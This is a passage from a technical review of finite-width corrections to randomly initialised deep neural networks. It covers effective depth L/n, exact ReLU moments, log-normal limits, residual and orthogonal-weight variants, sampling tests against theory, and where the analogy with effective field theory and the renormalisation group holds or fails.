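K and V scale with different powers of depth in the four rows, but V/K² grows linearly with depth in all of them. Roberts and Yaida call such a quantity relevant, which is the renormalisation-group term for an effect that grows along the flow. A later section covers how well this language applies to neural networks.

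The shift of the average, S, needs separate treatment. It is zero at a single input for the scale-invariant class. For the K* = 0 class, S tends to the constant −1/(3a), so the corrected two-point correlator is

E[z²] ≈ (1/a) (1/ℓ − 1/(3n)).

The relative shift is −ℓ/(3n), which also grows with depth. Retuning C_W can remove this shift, but not the growth of V. The critical C_W came from the infinite-width kernel map, and a finite network has a slightly different critical value. Roberts and Yaida find that multiplying C_W by 1 + 2/(3n) cancels the constant part of S, so the relative shift no longer grows at this order. At width 100, this changes C_W from 1 to 1.0067.

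The bias variance C_b must be tuned even more carefully. A C_b of order 1/n makes the relative shift grow as ℓ²/n, which reaches order one at a depth of about √n. In a sine network of width 100, C_b = 0.01 stops the kernel from decaying below about 0.1 and leaves χ near 0.8. Each further order in 1/n requires another adjustment. Roberts and Yaida point out that these adjustments soon become smaller than the precision with which a computer stores C_W and C_b, so in practice nobody can tune a large network to criticality if it is as deep as it is wide.

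### A deep ReLU network solved exactly

The recursions keep only the leading power of 1/n. We can calculate how much they miss in a deep ReLU network with C_W = 2 and no biases, because its fourth moment has an exact formula at any depth and width.

Once the layers below are fixed, the preactivations of layer ℓ are z_j = √G^(ℓ) g_j, where the g_j are independent standard Gaussians. The ReLU passes a positive factor straight through, so σ(z_j)² = G^(ℓ) σ(g_j)². The next variance is therefore

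G^(ℓ+1) = G^(ℓ) A, with A = (2/n) Σ_j σ(g_j)².

The factor A depends only on the g_j of its own layer, so it is independent of G^(ℓ) and of the factors from all the other layers. As in the calculation for one hidden layer, its mean is 1 and its variance is 5/n, so E[A²] = 1 + 5/n. Since G^(1) = K is fixed, G^(ℓ) is K times a product of ℓ−1 independent factors, and

E[z⁴] = 3E[(G^(ℓ))²] = 3K² (1 + 5/n)^(ℓ−1).

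The perturbation series is the binomial expansion of this power. Its first-order term, 5(ℓ−1)/n, equals V/(nK²), which agrees with the recursion. Its second-order term is 25/n² times the number of pairs of hidden layers.

| Hidden layers (n = 100) | Exact E[z⁴]/(3K²) | To first order | To second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 10 | 1.629 | 1.5 | 1.6125 |
| 20 | 2.653 | 2.0 | 2.475 |
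| 50 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 6.56 |
| 100 | 131.5 | 6 | 18.4 |

After 10 hidden layers, the first-order value is 8 per cent too low and the second-order value is 1 per cent too low. After 100 hidden layers, the first-order value is too low by a factor of about 22. The series is still valid there, since it is a finite sum of positive terms. But the terms grow until the fourth order, and the sum comes within 5 per cent of the exact answer only at the eighth. A general calculation at that order would need connected correlators of up to 18 points.

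When n is large, (1 + 5/n)^L is close to exp(5L/n), so width and depth enter only through the ratio L/n. The constant is 5 for a ReLU network and 2 for a linear network, and in the K* = 0 class, which includes tanh, the first-order term is (2/3)L/n. The expansion parameter is therefore L/n times a constant that depends on the architecture, rather than 1/n. To first order, a ReLU network needs 7.5 times the width of a tanh network of the same depth to have the same relative variance.

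### Hanin's theorem on higher cumulants

The previous section's ranking of terms by powers of 1/n holds at fixed depth. Hanin proves how depth changes it for the K* = 0 class at criticality. Divide the k-th cumulant of G, which fixes the connected 2k-point correlator, by K^k. For k = 2, 3 and 4, the result is

C_(2k) (L/n)^(k−1),

up to corrections of relative size 1/L and terms of order 1/n^k. The constants C_(2k) are the same for every activation function in the class. Each power of 1/n thus arrives with a power of L, and Hanin calls L/n the effective depth of the network.

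C₄ = 2/3, as derived above. For C₆, the January 2023 version of Hanin's paper gives 28/15, which seems to be a mistake. Its six-point recursion has the coefficient −3/8 on the F″V² term, but a Taylor expansion of the kernel map gives +3/4. With +3/4, the recursion yields C₆ = 16/15. The power of L/n is the same either way.

The theorem is limited for very deep networks because the constants in the terms of order 1/n^k may depend on L. It therefore applies when the depth is first fixed at a large value and the width then goes to infinity. When L is comparable to n, the neglected terms could be as large as the leading one. This happens in the exact ReLU formula, where the second-order term exceeds the first once 5L/n is above about 2.

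Gradients fluctuate more than outputs. For the same class of networks, Hanin considers the derivative of a preactivation with respect to one component of the input. The variance of this derivative, given the layers below, also differs from network to network. The relative variance of that conditional variance is (8/3)L/n, four times the value for the preactivation. The derivatives with respect to the first layer's weights behave similarly. When L/n is large, some of them are far larger than others, so a step of gradient descent changes some weights drastically and others hardly at all. Hanin proves that this version of the exploding and vanishing gradient problem occurs if and only if L/n is large.

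### One condition for every correlator

Criticality as defined above constrains the two-point correlator of nearby inputs. The network has infinitely many connected correlators, each a function of many inputs, but only two variances to tune. V or the eight-point correlator could have grown exponentially even in a network whose kernel is well behaved.

At a single input, the recursion rules this out. It multiplies the inherited part of the k-th cumulant of G by χ^k, because the kernel map acts on each of the k factors of G with slope χ. If χ = 1, this multiplier is 1 for every k.

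Banta and colleagues extend the argument to arbitrary inputs. They define a general susceptibility χ(x₁,x₂;y₁,y₂), which measures how much the average of G(x₁,x₂) changes when the average of G(y₁,y₂) in the layer below changes slightly. In their diagrams, χ is the part that appears twice in the two-neuron diagram for V. To find how a small change in the 2k-point correlator passes through a layer, they attach k copies of this part to the changed correlator. At leading order, the change in the next layer is therefore just a symmetrised product of k susceptibilities.

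One condition then covers every correlator. A change in G(x₁,x₂) at one layer must produce a change of the same size in G(x₁,x₂) at the next layer and no change for other pairs of inputs. Banta and colleagues show that the usual tuning, χ = χ⊥ = 1, implies this condition at the fixed point for activation functions in the scale-invariant and K* = 0 classes, to leading order in 1/n. They do not claim it for every activation function.

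The condition prevents exponential growth but not power laws. Each layer still adds its own variation, so V/K² grows linearly with depth even in a perfectly tuned network. The kernel also keeps moving slowly near the fixed point, because the condition concerns only infinitesimal changes. For example, Roberts and Yaida calculate that in an infinitely wide ReLU network, the angle between the preactivations of two inputs falls as 3π/ℓ. If the inputs start at right angles, their preactivations are only about 5 degrees apart after 100 layers.

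### Depth and width growing together

If the answer depends on L/n, the natural limit for a deep network takes L and n to infinity with their ratio ξ = L/n fixed. The infinite-width limit in the first section is the case ξ = 0.

For the ReLU network, the product formula gives the limit directly. The logarithm of G is log K plus a sum of L independent terms log A. Each term has variance close to 5/n and mean close to −5/(2n). The mean is negative because the logarithm is concave, even though A itself averages to one. The central limit theorem now applies to the sum over layers, so log G becomes Gaussian with mean log K − 5ξ/2 and variance 5ξ. A variable whose logarithm is Gaussian is called log-normal. Hanin writes the limit of the preactivation as

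z = √K · Z₁ · exp(−5ξ/4 + √(5ξ/4) Z₂),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. At ξ = 0 the exponential equals one and the Gaussian returns.

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021) reached the same mixture by a different method in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*. They derived the exact density of the preactivations at any finite width and depth, as a sum over the possible numbers of active neurons in each layer. Each term is a Meijer G-function, one of a family of special functions that includes the exponential and the Bessel functions. They then showed that the moments approach those of a Gaussian times a log-normal variable, and found that this mixture also fits networks of ordinary size well.

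The exact density also contains a contribution that the 1/n expansion cannot reproduce. If every neuron in some layer receives a negative preactivation, a network without biases outputs exactly zero. In one layer of width n this has probability 2^(−n), which has no expansion in powers of 1/n. The effect is negligible at width 100, but at width 5 the formula of Noci and colleagues implies that 96 per cent of networks with 100 hidden layers output zero for any given input.

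In the joint limit, the typical value of G falls below its mean. At ξ = 1 the mean is still K, but the median is only e^(−5/2) K ≈ 0.08K, and about 87 per cent of networks have a G below the mean. The fourth moment depends on even rarer networks. With 100 hidden layers of width 100, half of its value of 131.5 comes from networks whose G is more than a thousand times the mean, and fewer than one network in 100,000 has a G that large. A sample of a few thousand networks of this depth and width would almost certainly give a fourth moment far below the exact one.

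No fixed order of the expansion describes this regime. The moments in the limit are

E[z^(2m)] = (2m)!/(2^m m!) · K^m · exp(5ξ m(m−1)/2),

and a truncated series replaces the exponential by a polynomial in ξ. The exponent grows roughly as m², so higher moments fail first. At ξ = 0.1, the fourth moment is 1.65 times the Gaussian value and the first-order formula gives 1.5. The eighth moment is 20 times the Gaussian value and the first-order formula gives 4. Moments that grow this fast do not even determine the distribution, because other distributions share all of them. A complete list of correlators would therefore still leave the output distribution of such a network undetermined.

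For activation functions outside the scale-invariant class, Hanin only conjectures that a limiting distribution exists and that it depends on σ and ξ alone. For tanh, this limit is unlikely to be the same log-normal mixture. A log-normal G with relative variance (2/3)ξ would have a third cumulant of (4/3)ξ² at leading order, but the K* = 0 class, which includes tanh, has (16/15)ξ². The smaller value fits the mechanism described above, in which flattening reduces the largest values of G.

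The angle between inputs also shrinks with depth, so all inputs of a given size end up with the same output when L goes to infinity. Hanin suggests that a useful limit for the whole function would have to magnify distances between inputs as the depth grows, but leaves open how to construct it.

### Residual connections

The growth per layer depends on the architecture, so changing the architecture can slow it. A residual network passes each layer's values forward and adds a correction, h′ = αh + βWσ(h). Choosing α² + β² = 1 keeps the average size constant at criticality. A plain network is the case α = 0.

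With a linear activation function the calculation is again exact. Let q be the average of h² over the layer. Given h, the new q equals the old one times

α² + 2αβ g₁/√n + β² Σ_j g_j²/n,

where the g_j are independent standard Gaussians. The factor has mean 1 and variance

(2/n) β² (2 − β²).

Each layer's variance is the familiar 2/n at β = 1 and 0.38/n at β² = 0.1, less than a fifth as much. With 100 layers of width 100, E[q²] grows by a factor of 7.2 in the plain network and 1.46 in the residual network with β² = 0.1. If β² is 1/L, the variances of all the layers add up to about 4/n at any depth.

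The nonlinear case is harder because the factors from successive layers are no longer independent. The identity path copies each neuron's value forward, so the pattern of active neurons changes only gradually. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (2021) treats this case for residual networks in the joint limit of depth and width. The logarithm of the signal's size is still a sum over layers, and although the terms are now weakly dependent, a central limit theorem for such sums gives a Gaussian. Residual connections therefore reduce the effective depth without changing the log-normal form.

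A network of fixed width n also has an infinite-depth limit if the corrections shrink as layers are added. In this limit, the network becomes a random process in continuous time. Brownian motion drives each neuron with a strength set by the size of the whole layer's activations, divided by √n. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (2022) bounds the variance of the logarithm of the activations' size in this process. The bound is proportional to the elapsed time, not to the number of layers, and part of it falls as 1/n.

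### Orthogonal weights

Another way to reduce the fluctuations is to change the distribution of the weights. Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, replace each Gaussian weight matrix by a random orthogonal matrix, scaled so that each weight still has variance C_W/n. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Its entries are slightly dependent, since every row must have the same length and be perpendicular to the others. The dependence disappears at infinite width, so the kernel map and the critical values of C_W and C_b stay the same. It does change V, whose recursion at a single input becomes

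V^(ℓ+1) = C_W² (⟨σ⁴⟩ − 3⟨σ²⟩²) + χ² V^(ℓ).

The only difference is the factor 3. For a linear network, the bracket is the fourth cumulant of a Gaussian, which is zero, so no layer adds to V. If the input also has n components, the first layer already has V = −2K², up to higher orders in 1/n, and V keeps this value at every depth. The preactivations of each layer are then exactly uniformly distributed on a sphere whose radius is the length of the input.

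V cannot be negative with Gaussian weights, because V/n is then a variance. Here V is negative because the sum of the squared preactivations in a layer is fixed, so if one neuron has a large preactivation, the others tend to have smaller ones. The variance of the average of z² over a layer is (2K² + V)/n at leading order. This is zero when V = −2K², so the size of the layer's signal does not vary between networks.

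For tanh, the bracket is not zero, but it begins at order K³ instead of K². The argument that gave the slope of 2/3 now gives a constant, V/K² = −2, at large depth. Day and colleagues confirmed that the starting value does not matter. They drew only the first layer from a Gaussian, and V/K² began at zero and drifted to −2.

The ReLU benefits much less from orthogonal weights. With C_W = 2, the bracket contributes 4 × (3/2 − 3/4) K² = 3K² per layer, so V/K² = 3ℓ − 5. The slope is 3 instead of the 5 that Gaussian weights give, but the growth is still linear because the ReLU discards a varying share of the vector's length at each layer, even though the orthogonal matrix preserves it.

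Day and colleagues also measured the correlators of the NTK at initialisation with orthogonal weights, for which they had no formula. These levelled off at a depth of about 20, whereas with Gaussian weights they grow without bound. Smaller fluctuations are not necessarily an advantage, because some of the same 1/n effects let a finite network learn features from its data. The best ratio of depth to width for training is therefore a separate question, which a later section covers.

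## How closely do the corrections match sampled networks?

The recursions for K, V and S follow from the definition of the ensemble, and Hanin proved the ordering in powers of 1/n that they rely on. These results establish that the formulas hold at very large width, but they leave open how wide a network has to be before the neglected terms stop mattering. One can find out by drawing many random networks, averaging a quantity over them and comparing the average with the formula. This also catches mistakes in the long algebra.

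### GELU networks at the fourth layer

Guillen and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests in 2026. They sampled fully connected networks with GELU activations, no biases and C_W = 1.983, and studied the fourth layer, with hidden layers up to 220 neurons wide. The inputs were four random vectors with four components each. At each width they drew a million networks to measure the two-point correlator and 100,000 to measure the average NTK, which takes more computation because it needs gradients.

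For both quantities, the infinite-width value differs clearly from the samples in narrow networks, while the first-order formula (K + S/n for the correlator) agrees closely with them once the width reaches about 20. This holds for single inputs and for pairs of different inputs.

A plot of K + S/n mostly tests K, because S/n is a small part of the total. Guillen and colleagues therefore also subtracted the infinite-width value from the sampled average and multiplied the difference by n. The result approaches S as n grows, as predicted. But this test gets harder with width, because multiplying by n also magnifies the noise. With a single neuron read from each of a million networks, the average of z² has a standard error of about 0.0014K, so at n = 220 the estimate of S is uncertain by about 0.3K. Rounding errors add to the noise, so the group initialised the networks in double precision.

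They also sampled V and four similar tensors, which describe how the NTK fluctuates and how it covaries with the preactivations. For V they used 100 batches of 100,000 networks, and for the others 100 batches of 1,000. All five approach their leading-order values as the width increases.

The figure of 20 applies to averages, and fluctuations can need a larger width. In a ReLU network with C_W = 2 and no biases, the exact formula from the previous section gives n[(1 + 5/n)³ − 1]K² for the quantity estimated by sampling V in the fourth layer. At n = 20 this is 27 per cent higher than the leading-order value of 15K², although the average variance has no error. At n = 220 the gap is 2 per cent.

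### The cost of several inputs

With several inputs, the recursions contain integrals over up to four correlated Gaussian variables, and these integrals have no closed form for most activation functions. Guillen and colleagues appear to be the first to have solved the first-order equations numerically for arbitrary inputs.

Evaluating every integral directly would take far too long. Many integrands depend on only some of the four variables, so the program integrates out the others exactly, leaving a smaller integral. It also drops derivatives that vanish, uses the symmetries of the tensors and stores each integral for reuse. Computing each tensor then takes between a few minutes and an hour on a laptop, for networks of up to five layers. The sampling took up to three hours per activation function on graphics processors.

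V has 55 independent entries per layer for four inputs, but would have almost 13 million for a hundred. This is one reason the tests use so few inputs.

### Networks that should have no correction

For some networks, the theory predicts that the average has no finite-width correction. Guillen and colleagues tested this with four-layer networks without biases. They measured the relative gap between the sampled average and the infinite-width value for both the two-point correlator and the NTK.

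| Activation function | Networks sampled | Correction at equal inputs | Correction at distinct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 million | none | none |
| ReLU | 5 million | none | yes, shrinking with width |
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.1 below zero) | 5 million | none | yes, shrinking with width |
| GELU | 500,000 | yes, shrinking with width | yes, shrinking with width |

For the two-point correlator, the pattern matches the curvature of the kernel map. The ReLU's map is straight for a single input and curved for two. The GELU's map is curved even for a single input, but only at moderate input sizes, because the GELU behaves like a ReLU at very large inputs and like a linear function at very small ones. Guillen and colleagues multiplied their inputs by 0.53 to make the GELU's correction easier to see.

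### Depth scans

The scans over depth used ReLU networks of up to 30 layers with 200 neurons per layer, and set C_W below, at and above the critical value of 2. Averaged over 1,000 networks, the NTK at C_W = 2 grew linearly with depth, and for equal inputs it followed the predicted line |x|²ℓ/n₀. The NTK decayed exponentially with depth below the critical value and grew exponentially above it.

Banta and colleagues had already run scans of this kind for the kernel and for selected entries of V. Guillen and colleagues measured the same entries of V at width 300, using 1,000 batches of 10,000 networks, and fitted a power law in depth. They also measured and fitted the four NTK tensors, using much smaller samples of 10 batches of 600 networks at width 200. All the entries they tested followed power laws at C_W = 2.

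This result supports the claim that one condition keeps every correlator from exploding, but 30 layers is a short range. At a single input, the exact fourth moment grows exponentially with depth, by a factor of 1 + 5/n per layer. At width 300 this is 1.7 per cent per layer, which is hard to tell from a power law over 30 layers. At layer 30, the sampled V should be 27 per cent above the leading-order line, and a local fit should give an exponent near 1.26 instead of 1. The scans therefore separate critical networks from badly tuned ones, but they cannot show that a critical network of fixed width stays stable at any depth.

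### The first tests, 2019 and 2020

Dyer and Gur-Ari tested only how correlators scale with the width n. They sampled networks with three hidden layers, linear, ReLU or tanh activations, and random four-dimensional inputs. The widths ranged from 128 to 8,192, with 1,000 networks at each. For each of six correlators, they fitted the exponent of n and compared it with the one their rule predicts.

Three of the six quantities are of order one at any large width: the two-point correlator, the full four-point correlator and the average NTK. Their fitted exponents were within 0.03 of zero. They are a weak test of finite-width effects, because the Gaussian part dominates the full four-point correlator. The other three quantities contain second or third derivatives with respect to the weights. For one of these, which appears in the rate of change of the NTK, the rule gives an exponent of −1, and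 the fitted exponents were −0.98, −1.03 and −1.01.

In one case the rule gave only an upper bound. For a correlator with three first derivatives and one third derivative, it gives an exponent of −1. The tanh networks had an exponent of −0.98, but the linear and ReLU networks had −2.01, so their correlators shrink faster with width than the rule requires. Dyer and Gur-Ari note that a full analysis of the diagrams gives the tight bound in such cases.

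Yaida also tested the coefficients, and compared whole distributions. The input was one 784-pixel MNIST image of a handwritten digit. The networks had a single output and either one hidden layer of n neurons or two hidden layers of n and 2n neurons. For each width, Yaida sampled a million networks and plotted the density of their outputs against the first-order prediction. The widths at which the curves still agree vary by a factor of ten. The theory accounts for most of this variation, as the last column shows. That column gives V/(nK²), the predicted relative variance of G for the output layer, calculated from Yaida's recursion (n here is the width of the last hidden layer).

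| Activation function | Hidden layers | Agreement down to a first-layer width of about | Relative variance of G at that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Linear | 2 | 10 | 0.30 |
| ReLU | 1 | 30 | 0.17 |
| ReLU | 2 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic, z² | 1 | 30 | 0.36 |
| Quadratic, z² | 2 | 100 | 0.48 |

The limits are rough because they come from curves plotted at only a handful of widths, but the relative variance, V/(nK²), varies much less at the limit than the width does. To judge whether a network is wide enough, a reader can compute this ratio and be wary once it passes a few tenths.

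The same paper has a second experiment, on Bayesian inference, which conditions the ensemble of random networks on a set of training examples. Yaida computed the 1/n correction to the average prediction for a network with one hidden layer and quadratic activation, and measured the corrected prediction's classification accuracy on 10,000 MNIST test images. With few training examples, accuracy peaked at a finite width, which suggests a use for the correction. But the experiment only evaluates the corrected formula at different values of 1/n and doesn't compare it with sampled networks, so it isn't evidence that the correction is accurate.

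In *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, Halverson, Maiti and Stoner studied three kinds of network with one hidden layer. They measured correlators of up to six points and found that these approach the Gaussian values as the width grows. They then fitted a single constant, the quartic coupling, to the measured four-point correlator and used it to predict the six-point correlator and the four-point correlator at new inputs. Both predictions agreed with the experiments.

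The two predictions are not equally demanding. For one neuron at one input,

E[z⁶] = 15 E[z²]³ + 15 E[z²] E_c[z⁴] + E_c[z⁶],

and the last term is of order 1/n². In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons it makes up 0.4 per cent of the total. Anyone who knows the two- and four-point correlators can therefore predict the six-point one almost perfectly, whatever the action looks like. The prediction at new inputs is more informative, because a coupling that varied strongly with the input would have failed it. But the coupling was fitted, while the recursions compute V from C_W and the activation function with nothing left to adjust.

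### Why high cumulants need so many networks

A connected correlator is a small difference between moments and their products, which are of order one. The 2k-point correlator is of order 1/n^(k−1), but the sampling noise does not shrink with n. For a nearly Gaussian variable with variance K, the standard errors of the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants over N networks are about √(24/N) K², √(720/N) K³ and √(40320/N) K⁴.

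For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and C_W = 2, measuring a cumulant to within 10 per cent from one neuron per network takes about this many networks:

| Cumulant | Exact value at n = 100 | Networks needed | Growth with width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.15 K² | 110,000 | n² |
| Sixth | 0.066 K³ | 17 million | n⁴ |
| Eighth | 0.059 K⁴ | 1.2 billion | n⁶ |

These numbers are somewhat too low, since fat tails add noise. At a width of 1,000, estimating the sixth cumulant would require more than 100 billion networks.

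V can be measured with fewer networks, because V/n is also the covariance between the squares of two different neurons in the same layer. Guillen and colleagues average over all such pairs. With 100 neurons in both the hidden layer and the layer being measured, this cuts the number of networks needed for 10 per cent accuracy from 110,000 to roughly 400. The method also works for higher cumulants, but the signal still shrinks by a factor of n at each step. Nearly all published comparisons stop at four points and at first order in 1/n. Guillen and colleagues mention some checks at order 1/n², which found no contradictions.

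### Moments can agree while the tails do not

A formula can get the low moments right and still be badly wrong about rare outputs, because low moments depend mainly on outputs within a few standard deviations of zero. A linear network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and C_W = 1 is a convenient example because its exact output density is known. G follows a gamma distribution, and averaging over it gives a Bessel function.

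The first-order density for this network has exactly the right second and fourth moments, and its sixth moment is 1.5 per cent too low. For outputs more than four standard deviations from zero, it gives a probability of 0.00024, while the true value is 0.00030. Beyond six standard deviations, it gives 3 × 10⁻⁸, while the true value is 6 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 20 times as much.

A sample of a million networks would contain about 300 outputs beyond four standard deviations and probably none or one beyond six, so histograms like Yaida's can't reveal the larger error. Adding the next orders in 1/n moves the problem further into the tail but doesn't remove it, because the correction at each order is a polynomial times a Gaussian, while the true density falls off only exponentially.

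### Other architectures

Almost all of this evidence comes from fully connected networks with a few layers and inputs. The main exception is Kawase and Ota's work on residual networks, described earlier. Guillen and colleagues restrict their equations to fully connected networks, and say that other architectures would need modified diagram rules but pose no conceptual obstacle.

For transformers, the theory has so far been used mainly to choose settings. In *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023), Dinan, Yaida and Zhang calculate the statistics of preactivations from input to output, use them to decide how the initialisation variances should scale with width, and study how these choices work in practice. This tests the scaling rules, but a good training run would not show whether a 1/n coefficient such as V is right.

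*Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds a small check on networks with one hidden layer. It compares the kernel G of a finite ReLU network with its infinite-width limit and finds that the error falls as 1/√n. This error is the spread of G between networks, and the central limit theorem already predicts that rate. The paper's plot of the fourth cumulant against width seems to show the 1/n formula rather than measured values, so it cannot count as a test.

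## Where does the comparison with effective field theory hold, and where does it fail?

Physicists and network theorists both compute averages over nearly Gaussian distributions. Wick's rule, connected correlators, diagrams and loop counting apply to any such average, so this algebra carries over exactly. Networks are easier in one respect, because a layer evaluated on a finite set of inputs has finitely many variables and its correlators are finite without renormalisation. Field theorists developed renormalisation because their sums over ever shorter distances gave infinite answers.

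Effective field theory also makes assumptions about space, scale and the origin of the couplings, and neural networks satisfy only some of them.

### Inputs are not positions in space

The comparison treats a network's input as a position in space. Interactions in physics are usually local, meaning that fields interact only at the same position. As a result, distant fluctuations are nearly independent, and in a theory of massive particles their connected correlators fall exponentially with distance.

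ReLU networks don't behave this way. With one hidden layer, C_W = 2 and no biases, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the variance G by exactly 100 in every draw of the weights. The relative covariance between G at the two inputs is therefore 5/n, however far apart they are along the same direction. The covariance depends instead on the angle between the inputs. It is zero for inputs at right angles and −K²/n for opposite inputs of equal length, because a neuron that is active for one of the opposite inputs is inactive for the other.

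Physicists use non-local theories when they need them. For example, removing the electromagnetic field from a description of electrons in a metal leaves a Coulomb force between distant electrons. But locality greatly simplifies the work by replacing a function of four positions with one number.

The fitting experiment in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, described earlier, bears on whether networks allow that saving. At new inputs, predictions from a local term with a single constant were accurate to within 0.03 per cent for all three architectures. Adding a non-local term, a double integral of f(x)²f(y)², improved the predictions only for ReLU networks.

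The choice of inputs limits what this test can show about locality. The ReLU networks had no biases and their inputs were single positive numbers, so f(x) is exactly x·f(1) and every four-point correlator is a constant times x₁x₂x₃x₄. Both the local and the non-local term predict this form, so the fit can't distinguish them. For a second architecture, with a Gaussian-shaped kernel, all the inputs lay within 0.01 of zero. The kernel between any two of them differs from 1 by at most 0.02 per cent, so one constant is enough whether the interaction is local or not.

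### Layers as scale

Kenneth Wilson's renormalisation group starts from a field that fluctuates on all length scales. Each step averages over the fastest-varying part of the field, which leaves an effective action for the rest. A change of units then restores the original resolution, so that the new couplings can be compared with the old ones. Couplings that grow from step to step are called relevant, those that shrink are called irrelevant, and those that do neither are called marginal.

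Roberts and Yaida treat the preactivations of all the layers together as the field. Averaging over the layers in order, starting with the first, leaves an effective action for the output, and K and V change at each step as running couplings do. They call this "representation group flow", after the renormalization group, and match the input side of the network to short distances and the output side to long ones. As in physics, averaging deletes information, so the flow can't be reversed. Different starting points can also converge, which is why tanh and sine networks share the growth rate of 2/3 per layer.

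The equations also have the same form near criticality. In a critical tanh or sine network, each layer lowers K by about aK². Each of Wilson's steps likewise lowers the quartic coupling of φ⁴ theory in four dimensions by an amount proportional to the coupling's square. K therefore falls as one over the number of layers, and the coupling as one over the number of steps. Each step multiplies the shortest remaining length by a fixed factor, so the number of steps corresponds to the logarithm of length.

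The steps are different, though. One of Wilson's steps keeps the slow part of the same field, whereas a step from one layer to the next leaves the next layer's neurons, which are new variables and usually as numerous as the old ones. These neurons respond to the same inputs x, and the step doesn't blur the differences between nearby inputs, so the layer number isn't a length scale in input space.

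A second difference is that a free theory doesn't stay free in a network of finite width. In field theory, integrating out the fast part of a free field leaves a free field, so a coupling that starts at zero stays at zero. In the network, a Gaussian layer produces a non-Gaussian one because the recursion for V contains a term that doesn't depend on the previous V. Suppose we slightly increase V in an early layer. In a critical ReLU network, the increase contributes the same amount to V/K² in every later layer, so it is marginal by Wilson's definition. In a tanh network, its contribution falls as one over the square of the depth, so it is irrelevant. Yet V/K² grows in both networks because every layer makes a new contribution to V. Roberts and Yaida call V/K² relevant because it grows, but in physics the word implies that an existing coupling is amplified.

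*Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* is more cautious about the layer flow and says it has a "spiritual resemblance" to the renormalisation group, a phrase borrowed from earlier work. It is cautious because each layer's effective action depends on that layer's width and on the activation function before it, so more than the couplings can change from one layer to the next. It adds that the analogy may be more direct if every hidden layer has the same width and activation function, which most of the formulas in the previous sections assume.

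Howard and colleagues treat the infinitely wide network as a Wilsonian fixed point and finite-width corrections as perturbations around it. They expect irrelevant corrections to disappear when one widens the network or coarse-grains the theory. But widening a network replaces it with a different ensemble, so it is not the same operation as coarse-graining, which describes the same ensemble with fewer variables. Infinite width is also not enough for a fixed point of the layer flow, because the kernel keeps changing with depth until it reaches K*.

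### Two other choices of scale

*Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* describes a flow in a cutoff on the inputs, not across layers. It restricts a local action, the integral of λf(x)⁴ over inputs, to inputs between −Λ and Λ, because the full integral is infinite for many kernels. The value of Λ is arbitrary, so the correlators must not depend on it, and this requirement determines how λ changes with Λ.

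For a ReLU network, the kernel between a fixed input and x grows in proportion to |x|. The diagram for the four-point correlator contains four such kernels, so the integrand grows as |x|⁴, and with d_in input dimensions the integral grows as Λ^(d_in+4). To compensate, λ must fall as Λ^−(d_in+4). With one-dimensional inputs, doubling Λ divides λ by 32. The paper drops the sextic term because its coupling falls faster, as Λ^−(d_in+6), and because the term is suppressed by a further power of 1/n.

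In the experiments, plots of log λ against log Λ were straight lines with the predicted slopes for one, two and three input dimensions. This agreement is little evidence about networks, because any correlator would have given the same slopes. The measured correlator does not depend on Λ, and λ is that correlator divided by an integral that grows as Λ^(d_in+4).

This flow keeps Wilson's classification of couplings and his principle that predictions can't depend on an arbitrary cutoff. But changing Λ doesn't average over any variables, and if x is a position, Λ is the size of a box rather than a shortest distance.

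Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2021), in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, propose the standard deviation of the weights as the scale, concentrating on kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs. This choice is natural for the first layer, because multiplying the standard deviation of its weights by s has exactly the same effect as multiplying every input by s, which zooms in or out on the random function. The zoom reproduces Wilson's change of units, but it can be undone, whereas a full Wilson step loses information.

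### Where the couplings come from

Physicists often don't know the theory underlying an effective theory, so they measure the effective theory's couplings. Experiments determined Fermi's constant, the coupling in Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, decades before anyone observed the W boson, the heavy particle responsible for the decay. Physicists can now calculate the constant from the W's mass M and coupling g, since it is proportional to g²/M².

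Networks at initialisation resemble the second situation. The width n corresponds to M², since the quartic coupling is of order 1/n. The underlying theory is the architecture, which fixes V through the recursions, so an experiment can prove the theory wrong without any fitting. This is an advantage over most effective theories.

The couplings in a neural network depend on the data. A local theory has the same λ at every point in space, while the layer action needs a value of V for every combination of up to four inputs, and new inputs add new values. *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* uses an argument from the physicist Gerard 't Hooft to suggest when a single number might be enough. He argued that a parameter can naturally be small if setting it to zero gives the theory an extra symmetry. If the kernel doesn't change when all inputs shift by the same amount, a constant λ preserves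 this symmetry and a varying λ breaks it, so the variation should be small. Most standard kernels, including the ReLU's, lack this symmetry.

### Influence runs one way

In a model of a magnet, neighbouring spins influence each other, so fixing one spin changes the statistics on both sides of it. In an untrained network, signals travel only forward, and an action that covers all the layers needs the ghost fields introduced in an earlier section to preserve this one-way dependence.

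Physical theories with such an arrow usually describe change over time. The random chain of variances G behaves like a particle in Brownian motion, so depth corresponds to time rather than length. This explains the growth that the layer flow has trouble with. The variance of a diffusing particle grows in proportion to time because new kicks keep arriving, and V/K² grows in proportion to depth because each layer adds new random fluctuations.

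Across the whole ensemble, the distribution of the earlier layers does not depend on the later ones. But if we keep only the networks whose output has a given value, the distribution of the earlier layers changes.

### The negative quartic term

In φ⁴ theory the quartic term is positive, so the action rises in every direction and the density has a finite integral. A layer with Gaussian weights has a negative quartic term, as shown in earlier sections, so the density from the truncated action has an infinite integral.

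For a single neuron above one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons, this action stops rising a little over six standard deviations from zero. Beyond that point, the formula assigns higher probability to larger outputs.

The same negative sign appears in the theory of materials with random impurities. Averaging over a random coefficient in the quadratic term gives a negative quartic term that couples identical copies of the system. The neurons of a layer are such copies, and G is the random coefficient they share.

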